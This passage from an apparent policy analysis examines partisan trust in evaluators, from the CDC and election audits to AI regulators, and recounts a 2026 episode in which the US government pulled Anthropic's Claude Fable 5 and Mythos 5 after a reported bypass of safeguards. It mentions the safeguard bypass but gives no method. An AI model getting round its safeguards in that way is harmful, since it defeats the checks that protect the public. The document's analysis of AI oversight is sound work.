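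The later CDC figures help separate these explanations. Between April 2025 and January 2026, trust in the agency fell by about 15 points among Democrats and by 8 among Republicans, whose own party was in power. The president and the health secretary stayed the same throughout, so a theory based only on who governs would predict little change. Something the agency did, or something that happened to it, is a better explanation.

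The share of the public that trusted the CDC's vaccine information fell from 57% in July 2025 to 47% in January 2026 (KFF, 2026). The September figure was about the same as January's, so most of the drop came in late summer, when the news was about the agency's leadership. Kennedy had dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee in June, and the White House fired the agency's director in August. The administration also cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children, but it did so shortly before the January poll, too late to explain most of the decline.

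Independents again offer a rough benchmark for the effect of the agency's conduct. In Harvard's poll, their trust fell 30 points, from 77% to 47%. If conduct explains that fall, it would also explain about half of the Democrats' 58-point fall, leaving 28 points for party. Republicans' trust rose 4 points, which is 34 points more favorable than the change conduct alone would predict. This estimate is as imprecise as the one for elections, but it suggests that neither conduct nor party is a sufficient explanation by itself.

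PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* reports that 14% of Democrats in the Harvard poll approved of what federal health agencies had done in Trump's second term. Since 34% trusted the CDC's recommendations, at least 20% of Democrats must have trusted them without approving of the agencies' recent work. This is what Easton's diffuse support would look like, but a year earlier 92% of Democrats had trusted the CDC's recommendations.

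A stronger test would be a change of president that left an agency's staff and methods unchanged. That won't be possible at the CDC soon, because a Democratic president would probably reverse many of Kennedy's changes. Republicans would then be reacting to new recommendations as well as a political defeat.

### Vote audits

A vote audit usually compares a sample of paper ballots with the totals from the counting machines. Its verdict should be easier to accept than a court's or a health agency's, because the question it addresses has a definite answer.

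Maricopa County, the largest in Arizona, carried out such a check after Joe Biden narrowly won the state in 2020, and found no discrepancies. Republicans in the state Senate then ordered their own review. They hired Cyber Ninjas, a Florida company with no experience auditing elections, whose chief executive had spread claims that the election was stolen. In 2021 its workers recounted about 2.1 million ballots by hand and found 99 more votes for Biden and 261 fewer for Trump than in the official count.

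Someone who suspected the county's officials should have found this result more convincing than anything the county could publish, just as an "unsafe" verdict is more convincing from an evaluator suspected of serving industry. But the company's report also listed thousands of ballots as questionable. County officials rebutted these claims, while Trump said the review had uncovered fraud, so his supporters could accept the list and disregard the recount.

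The review did not settle the matter nationally, since many Republicans still believed in 2026 that the 2020 election was rigged. This doesn't show whether the review raised or lowered trust in Arizona, because belief in fraud was already widespread before the recount began, many people elsewhere probably never heard its result, and leaders gave their own accounts of it throughout. A correct count may also not be enough, since most voters hear about an audit from the news, and news corrections had little effect on Republicans in the experiment on fraud claims.

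For AI, the Maricopa review is mainly a warning about audits commissioned by the losing side. A developer that failed a national test could hire a friendly laboratory to repeat it. Even if the laboratory reached the same verdict, its report could list many doubts about the original test, which the developer's supporters could then quote.

### Where trust fell less

All the bodies in these cases showed the pattern to some degree, but some lost much less trust than others. The Supreme Court's 2000 decision in *Bush v. Gore* effectively decided a presidential election for the Republican candidate, yet Davis and Hitt cite research that found little lasting harm to the Court's legitimacy. Republican presidents had appointed two of the four dissenting justices. By 2022, justices' votes closely matched the party of the president who had nominated them, and the losing side could expect to keep losing.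 Losers have a reason to keep accepting a court's decisions when each side wins some important cases and the justices sometimes disappoint the party that chose them.

State and local health departments may also have kept more trust because they were further from the change in leadership. OrthoAtlanta's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* (2026) reports that trust in the CDC's recommendations fell from about 75% to 50%, while trust in state health departments fell from 80% to 66% and in local ones from 82% to 70%. Kennedy does not run the state and local departments, and they lost about half as much trust as the CDC. Some of the distrust still seems to have spread to them, although they had not changed in the same way. An AI evaluator could similarly lose trust because of a scandal at another evaluator.

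This comparison is weak evidence about what would protect an AI evaluator. It covers only a few American institutions, and the surveys asked different questions. Several conditions also changed at once. *Dobbs* took away a right that people had held for almost fifty years, whereas *Bush v. Gore* settled a single election, and partisan hostility was much greater by 2022. Local health departments may keep more trust because people meet their staff, whoever is in charge in Washington. Separating these influences requires experiments that vary one feature of an agency at a time.

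The comparison is still relevant to the US testing center, which, like the CDC, belongs to a department whose head the president chooses. If a new administration replaced the center's leaders and the verdicts then changed, the losing side would have to work out whether the models had changed or only the people judging them.

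## Public trust in AI oversight by party and country

Under President Biden, Republicans had less confidence than Democrats that the government could regulate AI effectively, but this reversed after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) compares a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026 with one from 2024. The table shows the share of each party, including independents who lean toward it, with little or no confidence.

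| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Republicans went from being 16 points more skeptical of the government than Democrats to 13 points less skeptical, a 29-point swing. Confidence in the 2024 vote count swung by more, 40 points, although the questions are too different for a close comparison. Democrats moved about twice as far as Republicans. Most Republicans lacked confidence in the government even with their own president in office.

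### Party or policy?

We would expect a swing like this if people trusted a regulator more when their own side runs it. But AI policy changed along with the president, so a Democrat who lost confidence may dislike the new policy. In *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters from September 2026, 80% of Democrats said they put safety ahead of innovation in AI, and 63% thought Trump did the opposite. Someone with both opinions has a good reason to lose confidence in the government, regardless of the president's party.

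Policy explains the Republican side of the swing less well. Republicans' confidence in the government rose even though 73% of them also put safety first in the same poll, and more of them thought Trump prioritized innovation (42%) than safety (28%). Majorities in both parties also think the government has done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

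The timing also suggests that the reversal had more to do with party than with policy. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a Pew survey from March 2025, two months after the inauguration, in which 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans distrusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. If that question is comparable with the later one, the whole reversal happened before most of the new policy existed, and the gap has not grown since. The comparison is imperfect because one question was about "the U.S." and the other about the US government. Trump had also revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, so respondents already had some new policy to react to.

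A better test would be a change of policy under the same president. The executive order of June 2026 came close because it added a voluntary government review of the most capable models. If Democrats were reacting mainly to policy, some should have given Trump credit for it. In September, only 4% of Democrats approved of his handling of AI and 86% disapproved. Without a similar poll from before the order, we can't tell whether those figures had improved, and many Democrats may have thought a voluntary review too weak.

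Opinions of AI companies also became more partisan, although the companies did not change hands in 2025. The party gap in Pew's question about companies swung by 13 points. A yearly poll of corporate reputations found a similar shift for OpenAI, whose score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). If those 13 points reflect a general change in how the parties feel about AI, only 16 of the 29 points are specific to the government. But Democrats may have come to see the companies as allies of the president, in which case his return also moved opinion of them and 16 points would underestimate its effect.

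### Trust in foreign regulators

Republicans and Democrats also differ in which governments they trust to regulate AI. In the March 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union (54%) than the United States, while about a third of Republicans trusted the EU. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China.

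Winning or losing an election can't directly explain the partisan split in Americans' trust in the EU to regulate AI, because no American party governs the EU. Members of each party may trust the regulator whose decisions they expect to like, and the EU has a reputation for strict rules. If so, people could also divide by party over an AI evaluator before it publishes its first evaluation.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* shows that the link with party also exists outside the United States. In most of the 25 countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. These governments differ widely in ideology and in their approach to AI, so American policy can't be the reason. However, a single survey can't show that trust changes when the government does, and people who support a government probably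 like its policies too.

In 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI had more trust in their own country to regulate it, with a gap of 35 points in Greece. General optimism may explain part of this gap. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analyzed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and found that optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favorable view of AI. Someone with that outlook may expect both the technology and its regulators to do well.

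Many people abroad would distrust a verdict from the American testing center. Pew Research Center found that across the 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the EU. Trust also varies with political views within foreign countries. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% of people on the left. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU, compared with 78% of non-supporters.

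### Agreement on independent review

The parties are much closer on whether anyone should check AI models. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults in June 2026, during a public dispute between Anthropic and the government over the safety of a model.

| Proposal | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review of the most powerful models | 91% | 87% |
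| Public disclosure of safety test results | 90% | 88% |
| Government power to block a model found to pose a risk | 83% | 80% |
| Government has the final say in disputes with AI companies | 53% | 52% |

Party made more difference when Verasight asked about the actual dispute. Among Republicans, 38% trusted the government more to determine whether the model was safe, and 9% trusted Anthropic more. Verasight gave no percentages for Democrats in its summary but reported that they also trusted the government more.

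Overall, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. If Republicans made up between 30% and 45% of the sample, about 25% of everyone else chose the government and about 17% chose Anthropic. The government's lead was around 8 points among Democrats and independents together, compared with 29 among Republicans. Party loyalty could explain the larger lead among Republicans, but not why Democrats, who overwhelmingly disapprove of Trump, still preferred his government to the company.

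In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 56% of respondents said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. This supports the idea that people would, on average, react less strongly to a safety verdict than to an election.

Verasight also tested how naming a politician affects support for a policy. Half the respondents read that Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, had proposed that AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund. The others read the same proposal from "a Senator". Republican support was 59% without his name and 48% with it. The margin of error on that 11-point difference is at least 7 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result still suggests that a policy with bipartisan support can lose some of that support when a prominent partisan adopts it, and the same could happen to an evaluator.

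Verasight, which sells polling, paid for its own survey. It has no obvious stake in how governments regulate AI, although a finding of rare bipartisan agreement is good publicity.

### Who counts as an independent expert

Independent experts usually rank first when pollsters ask people to choose who should oversee AI. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey about who should test AI systems before release. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a spring 2026 survey about whom Americans trust to govern AI. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports their answers on who should decide how AI is developed and used.

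| Survey | Independent experts | Government | Companies | Interest of the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | 72% | 48% | 37% | Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, promotes US competitiveness in AI |
| Fathom | 71% | 51% for agencies, 37% for elected officials | 61% | Fathom argues for giving third-party experts a role in oversight |
| Anthropic | 43% | More than 15% | 15% | Anthropic is one of the companies |

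The top ranking for experts is more believable because the sponsors have different interests and because Anthropic published such a low figure for companies like itself. Fathom's result deserves more caution because it matches what Fathom recommends. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, also put independent experts first.

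The surveys' other results mostly differ. Trust in companies ranges from 15% to 61%. Fathom found more trust in companies than in federal agencies, while the other two surveys found the reverse. Different wording probably explains much of this. "Tech companies" may be more likely than "AI companies" to remind people of a familiar phone or search engine. Deciding how AI is developed is also a broader power than running a test.

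"Independent experts" is similarly vague, so each respondent can imagine experts they would trust. A real evaluator has a director, funders and past verdicts, any of which can make people distrust it. The CDC employs experts, but most Democrats stopped trusting its recommendations within a year.

Fathom added trade-offs to its questions to make them more realistic. Support for verifying AI systems stayed at 86% when the question added "even if it slows innovation". Agreement weakened when the country would have to give something up. Asked to choose between international coordination on the most advanced AI and full American control, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose control. Republicans were the only group to favor control. People may find slower innovation easier to accept than a loss to their own side because it has no obvious victim.

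### Which kind of institution

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above".

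"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean distrust of every institution on the list. An evaluator that does good work could win over people with no opinion more easily than people who distrust all institutions.

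Sargent and colleagues also estimated that each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI, on a ten-point scale, was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" and about 11% higher odds of choosing private firms. Concern about China had no clear association with support for a multinational partnership. People who see AI as a contest between countries therefore seem to prefer an overseer from their own country.

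The question was about operating AI systems, not testing them, and someone might want a partnership to run a powerful model but an outside body to judge it. RAND does much of its work for the US government, and Sargent has also studied proposals for a multinational AI laboratory, but neither fact is a strong reason to doubt the results.

### What a conjoint experiment adds

A *conjoint experiment* shows people pairs of options whose features vary at random and asks them to choose one from each pair. Researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice, including features people might not admit to caring about. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

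Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. A proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The main measure is the *marginal mean*, the share of proposals with a given feature that people chose:

*Marginal mean of "safety" = P(chosen | the proposal aims at safety)*

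A marginal mean of 50% means that the feature made no difference. The means for safety and innovation differed by 12 percentage points, or about 56% against 44%. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim and people could not choose between aims. If *p* is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then:

*0.56 = 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × p*

This gives *p* ≈ 0.61, so people chose safety about six times in ten. The gap between governments and technology firms was only about 3 points. By the same calculation, people chose a government's proposal over a firm's about 53% of the time.

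The purpose of the rules therefore mattered about four times as much as who wrote them. This resembles the Swedish experiments, in which the result mattered more than the procedure. But a regulator's aim only roughly predicts its decisions, since one that puts safety first can still approve a model. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment also didn't include an independent evaluator as an option, so it can't confirm the polls on experts.

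They found that left-right ideology did not affect people's preferences about how to regulate AI, which seems to conflict with the partisan gaps in American polls. But their ideology score came from three questions about the economy, and the analysis pooled seven countries, so it could easily miss a disagreement between Democrats and Republicans. For example, their American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules. In a May 2026 poll reported by Fox News, about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. A similar split among the study's American respondents could look like no preference overall.

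Lundgren and Tallberg, academics at Swedish universities, registered their main hypotheses in advance, which limits their freedom to pick convenient results afterwards.

### Approval before and after a verdict

Almost all these surveys measure approval of an evaluator in the abstract. Respondents said whether they wanted independent review before any review had gone against them, and they weren't asked how they would react if one did. A hospital manager can sincerely support independent testing and still turn against the tester that blocks the model she had planned to buy.

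Some questions also assumed the evaluator was right. Verasight, for example, asked about blocking a system "if it is found to pose a risk". Most people would want to stop a dangerous model, but in a real case the losing side would usually say the finding was wrong. A harder question would be whether the government should be able to block a model when the developer's own experts dispute the finding.

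The polls help predict who would be disappointed by an evaluator's verdict. Since most people in both parties put safety first, a "do not release" verdict might please more of the public than a clearance would. If so, the evaluator would disappoint the most people by approving a controversial model, although blocking one would still disappoint the most powerful groups.

### An experiment that varies the verdict

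To measure the effect of an unwelcome verdict, researchers would have to vary the verdict. They could describe a new AI model and ask people whether they want the developer to release it, how dangerous they think it is and how much they trust the evaluator. A week later, the same people would read a report on the model. Every report would describe the test identically, but researchers would randomly assign the verdict ("safe" or "not safe") and the evaluator (a federal center or a group of independent experts).

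Everyone would then rate their trust in the evaluator, the fairness of the test and their willingness to accept the verdict. They would also say whether the evaluator should keep its role, which comes closer to legitimacy. The equation for the process-outcome interaction applies here too, with independence in place of fairness:

*Trust = constant + b × Favorable + c × Independent + d × (Favorable × Independent)*

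Suppose *b*, the gap in trust between winners and losers when the federal center decides, is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If *c* is 0.2 and *d* is zero, everyone trusts the experts more than the center, but an unwelcome verdict lowers trust in either by the same amount. If *d* is −0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.1 when the experts decide, so an independent evaluator loses less trust among people who dislike its verdict. Existing polls can't distinguish these two cases.

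Such an experiment would need about 4,500 people who want a particular verdict to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.05, assuming trust ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. If only 44% of the public has a preference, as in the Anthropic dispute, researchers would have to recruit about 10,000 people.

Invented verdicts would probably exaggerate the effect, as imaginary decisions seem to have done in Sweden. Researchers could instead randomly assign each person to read one of two real reports on similar models, one report favorable and the other unfavorable. They would also need a separate sample of people who work for AI developers or campaign against them, because a national survey would include too few such people to analyze.

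## The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models and the US testing center

On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told Sy and Hudgins of PBS that this was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for the public. The action is the closest the United States has come to a binding "do not release" verdict. Several people involved had already said whether the government should be able to block a model, so we can compare their earlier views with their reactions once they knew which company the decision had hurt.

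### From a voluntary order to a shutdown

News reports described the June 2 executive order in slightly different ways. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, wrote that it asked some companies for 30 days to review their models before release. Newsday (2026) described voluntary vetting before public release. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes the review voluntary and places it before a developer shares its model with other trusted partners.

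The order's promise not to create mandatory licensing covers only its section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, including the power to restrict exports.

Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, so it was still unfinished when Anthropic released the two models on June 9. Both ran on the same underlying system. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organizations that defend computer networks. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is its main cloud provider, reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the administration.

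The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) reports that officials called Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, citing a national security concern they did not define. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received notice of export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company would need a license to supply the models abroad or to anyone who was not a US citizen, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

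The directive applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not check users' nationality in real time. The administration seems to have wanted the models offline. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realizing the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

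Almost three weeks of technical talks followed. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless requests more often. On June 26 the government approved a set of US organizations to use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable was available worldwide the next day.

### Conflicting accounts

The two sides disagree about what happened and whether it was fair. The table also draws on Uren's *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (2026), which faults both sides, and Brown's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, a column in the libertarian magazine Reason that criticizes the government.

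| Question | Account that favors the government | Account that favors Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials object before the launch? | An official said the administration had asked Anthropic to delay (Uren) | Anthropic notified the government several times and it did not object (Brown) |
| Did Anthropic refuse to fix the weakness? | David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that Amodei refused (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | A person briefed on the talks said the company was happy to discuss it (The Philadelphia Inquirer) |
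| Was the weakness serious? | Amazon's warning alarmed officials, who then ran their own tests (Axios) | Less capable models could find the same software flaws (Anthropic) |
| What did the government's testing center think? | It judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate (Axios) | Its researchers agreed that the old and new safeguards were extremely strong (Anthropic) |

Both accounts of the testing center could be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still fail against one technique. But the first comes from an unnamed US official and the second from the company under review, so each side was using the center's authority to support its own case.

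Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the weakness was. The Commerce Department had reviewed and tested Fable before the dispute and found no significant concerns, and several officials told reporters that Amazon's document was misleading. Outside security specialists also said other models could do the same things. The government has not published its own test results, which might have supported its decision.

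### Earlier views on blocking a model

Two days before the directive, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Amodei also wanted mandatory third-party testing, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance.

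Anthropic objected when the government blocked its models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company still supported a power to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also disagreed with the decision, arguing that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. According to an analysis from Fudan University in China, the dispute exposed a gap between AI companies' safety claims and their interests.

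Anthropic was concerned about procedure before it lost, since its earlier proposal had warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". However, its conditions are loose enough that a company could use them to object to almost any decision. Accepting a costly block that met those conditions would be stronger evidence that Anthropic is acting on principle.

Sacks's position is harder to reconcile with his earlier views. In October 2025, when he was still the White House's lead adviser on AI, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that Anthropic was frightening the government into passing rules that would hurt its competitors. Calls from Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly led Trump to postpone the broader draft of the executive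 order in May 2026. Yet in June, Sacks defended a shutdown that went further than the voluntary review in the order Trump signed.

By August Sacks was again opposing any agency that approves models. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and warned of long queues for testing and approval. These positions are compatible if Sacks thinks the government should respond to a particular flaw without making every developer wait for permission. But when the controls ended, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That is much like what a licensing agency would do. Sacks supported such a strong intervention in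 only one case, which involved a company he had been attacking for months.

Other officials were divided, so being part of the administration did not by itself determine what they thought of the evidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote a post that used the dispute to defend an earlier decision to stop working with Anthropic but did not mention the safeguards. Some officials had been trying to end the administration's feud with the company and had promoted a contract between Anthropic and the NSA.

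### Rivals, campaigners and security specialists

Uren reports that Anthropic's competitors worried that the government would treat them in a similarly arbitrary way. If they had cared only about beating Anthropic, they should have welcomed the shutdown. They soon had a reason to worry, because on June 26 OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government had approved. Rivals may still have been thinking of their own interests, but they seem to have been more concerned about a later decision going against them than about gaining an advantage from this one.

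Amazon's behavior is also hard to explain as simple self-interest, because its warning led to the withdrawal of a leading product made by a company it had invested in. Amazon declined to say exactly what it had told the White House, so its reasons are unclear.

People who oppose regulation had little sympathy for Anthropic but still condemned the directive. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said the company had invited controls by raising alarm about its models, yet he called the decision "truly outrageous". He urged others to judge it on its merits and not to seek revenge on Anthropic. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's warnings more. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, also thought Anthropic bore some responsibility, because it had lobbied the government to take AI's dangers seriously and the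 government had listened.

Thierer's reaction shows that people can object to how the government treats a company they dislike, but he may not have cared more about the procedure than the result. He opposes government controls on AI, so he would probably have disliked a shutdown however officials had arranged it.

Supporters of stricter safety rules provide a better test, because the government had just taken a powerful model off the market. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argued for a stable regulatory system and criticized the administration's "ad hoc and wild swings". It also cited Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, who had supported the general direction of the June 2 order but wanted the framework to be binding. These writers did not simply welcome the shutdown, but they may not have thought Fable was dangerous, in which case it was not a victory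 for them either.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked the government to lift the controls. Cybersecurity Dive counted 76 signatures on the Monday after the directive, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 a day later. The signers did not all agree that AI needs regulation, but they agreed that any rules should rest on scientific evaluations, come from a democratic process, and give companies time to fix problems. They objected to the directive's result as well as its procedure. Many of them worked in security, and they complained that it had taken the best tools away from people who defend computer systems.

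### Was the procedure to blame?

Even an unbiased critic could find the procedure irregular. The government imposed controls about four hours after its first call to Anthropic that day. Its letter did not explain the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the weakness. There was no published threshold for when a weakness justified a shutdown. Anthropic later wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards.

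Some secrecy was reasonable, because attackers could have exploited a detailed public account of the weakness. But this doesn't explain why the letter gave so little information to Anthropic, which had to fix the weakness. Short notice would also make sense if officials believed attackers could use Fable immediately. But they acted without involving NSA officials, according to the Inquirer's sources, only ten days after the executive order had given the agency's director the job of deciding which models had dangerous cyber capabilities.

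Although the procedure was irregular, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whom Brown quotes, thought the directive had a plausible legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. He also noted that no government had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic therefore had no precedent for what officials would require.

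The company also had reasons to suspect that the administration was hostile to it. In February, during a dispute over military use of its models, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon then labeled it a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge temporarily blocked that decision after finding no legitimate basis for treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur. In the Swedish experiments, when an authority had a reputation for bias, giving people a chance to speak did little to make them accept its decision. Anthropic's staff might likewise have distrusted a hearing from this administration, even if it had given them one.

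Retaliation is one plausible motive, but the administration may also have been worried about advanced models in general, since it restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later. Still, it asked OpenAI to limit that model before a wide release, whereas it threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties after the public had started using Fable.

Foreign governments had their own reasons to distrust the decision. The directive treated people from allied countries the same as people from hostile ones. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, called it "absurd" that the United States would let companies export AI chips to China while denying leading American models to Canadians living in the US. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". By August, Kahn writes, the British government was reportedly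 studying the cost of losing access to American models. A carefully reasoned verdict might have reassured some allies about the US government's motives, but it would not have made them less dependent on the United States.

### What the case can show

We can't tell from the dispute how much of the criticism was about the procedure and how much was about the result, because most people who condemned the procedure also thought the government should not have blocked Fable. To separate the two, we would need to see how the same critics reacted to a similar shutdown with published evidence and a clear standard, or to an equally irregular decision whose result they liked.

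Events after June 30 offer a limited version of that second comparison. There was still no settled framework for approving models, but the result now favored Anthropic. The company had said that the government's action violated its principles, but it now described a "constructive resolution" and offered officials earlier access to its models. This fits the idea that a better result improves people's opinion of a process. However, Anthropic had also spent weeks presenting its case to government specialists, so the process had improved too. The company still depended on the administration's goodwill, so it had good reason to be polite. It kept asking for a durable, transparent process with equal rules for all developers, which is some evidence that its earlier objection was sincere.

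The case shows that people don't always approve of a procedure when it hurts a company they dislike or compete with. It provides much less evidence about ordinary citizens, more than half of whom had no opinion on the dispute in Verasight's poll. Journalists quoted executives, officials and specialists, most of whom already had strong views, and nobody measured their trust in the same way before and after the directive.

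### The testing center loses independence

The dispute came during a difficult year for the government's testing center, which began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On May 5, 2026, the administration announced new voluntary testing agreements between the center and developers, according to EY. Four weeks later, the executive order gave the NSA's director the main role. It did not name the center, although it told the responsible agencies to consult the head of the center's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

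The center therefore had expertise but little control over when the government acted. Commerce's testing had not revealed significant concerns about Fable, but the department's secretary signed the letter that forced it offline. Officials then relied on the center to decide whether Anthropic's fixes were adequate. An evaluator in this position can lose trust for a decision it did not make, because outsiders may not know how much of the decision came from its advice and how much from politicians' judgment.

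The testing center's leadership was also unstable. ABC News reports that the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

The center also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Without public reports, outsiders have no record to check the center's judgments against. As the dispute over Fable showed, they may have to rely on what a company or an unnamed official says the center found.

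By October the center had its current name, CAISSI, whose last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence". Someone who already distrusted the president might see his preferred term in the name as a sign of political influence, even though the name alone would not affect the quality of the center's tests.

In a more serious change, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 12, 2026), which summarized an article in The Information, a technology news site. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, the White House was becoming involved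 well before the dispute over Fable, and the June shutdown was not the original reason. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

On November 8, the Associated Press reported, in the article ABC News carried, that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who asked not to be named because they feared consequences for current staff. Both news reports rely on unnamed sources, but they come from different news organizations and describe a similar arrangement. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. Its statement said that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks and would ensure continued US leadership.

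Critics of the arrangement feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more funding. Both could happen, since an office with more money can run better tests but have less freedom to publish an unwelcome result.

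None of these reports shows that the White House has changed a finding. But outsiders can't easily check an informal arrangement, because there may be no written rule about who can see a report early or ask for changes. If CAISSI cleared a model from a company close to the president, a skeptic could suspect interference even if none had occurred. Publishing the evaluators' original findings alongside any later decision by political officials would make that suspicion easier to test. Moving the work to private evaluators would not remove suspicion of bias, since many depend on developers for access or money.

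## Choosing and paying the evaluators

In polls, people rank independent experts above governments and companies as judges of AI systems. The polls don't show whether people still care about independence when they dislike the experts' decision. The independence of today's private evaluators is also debatable, because they rely on developers for access and often sign contracts with them.

### How much independence matters to the public

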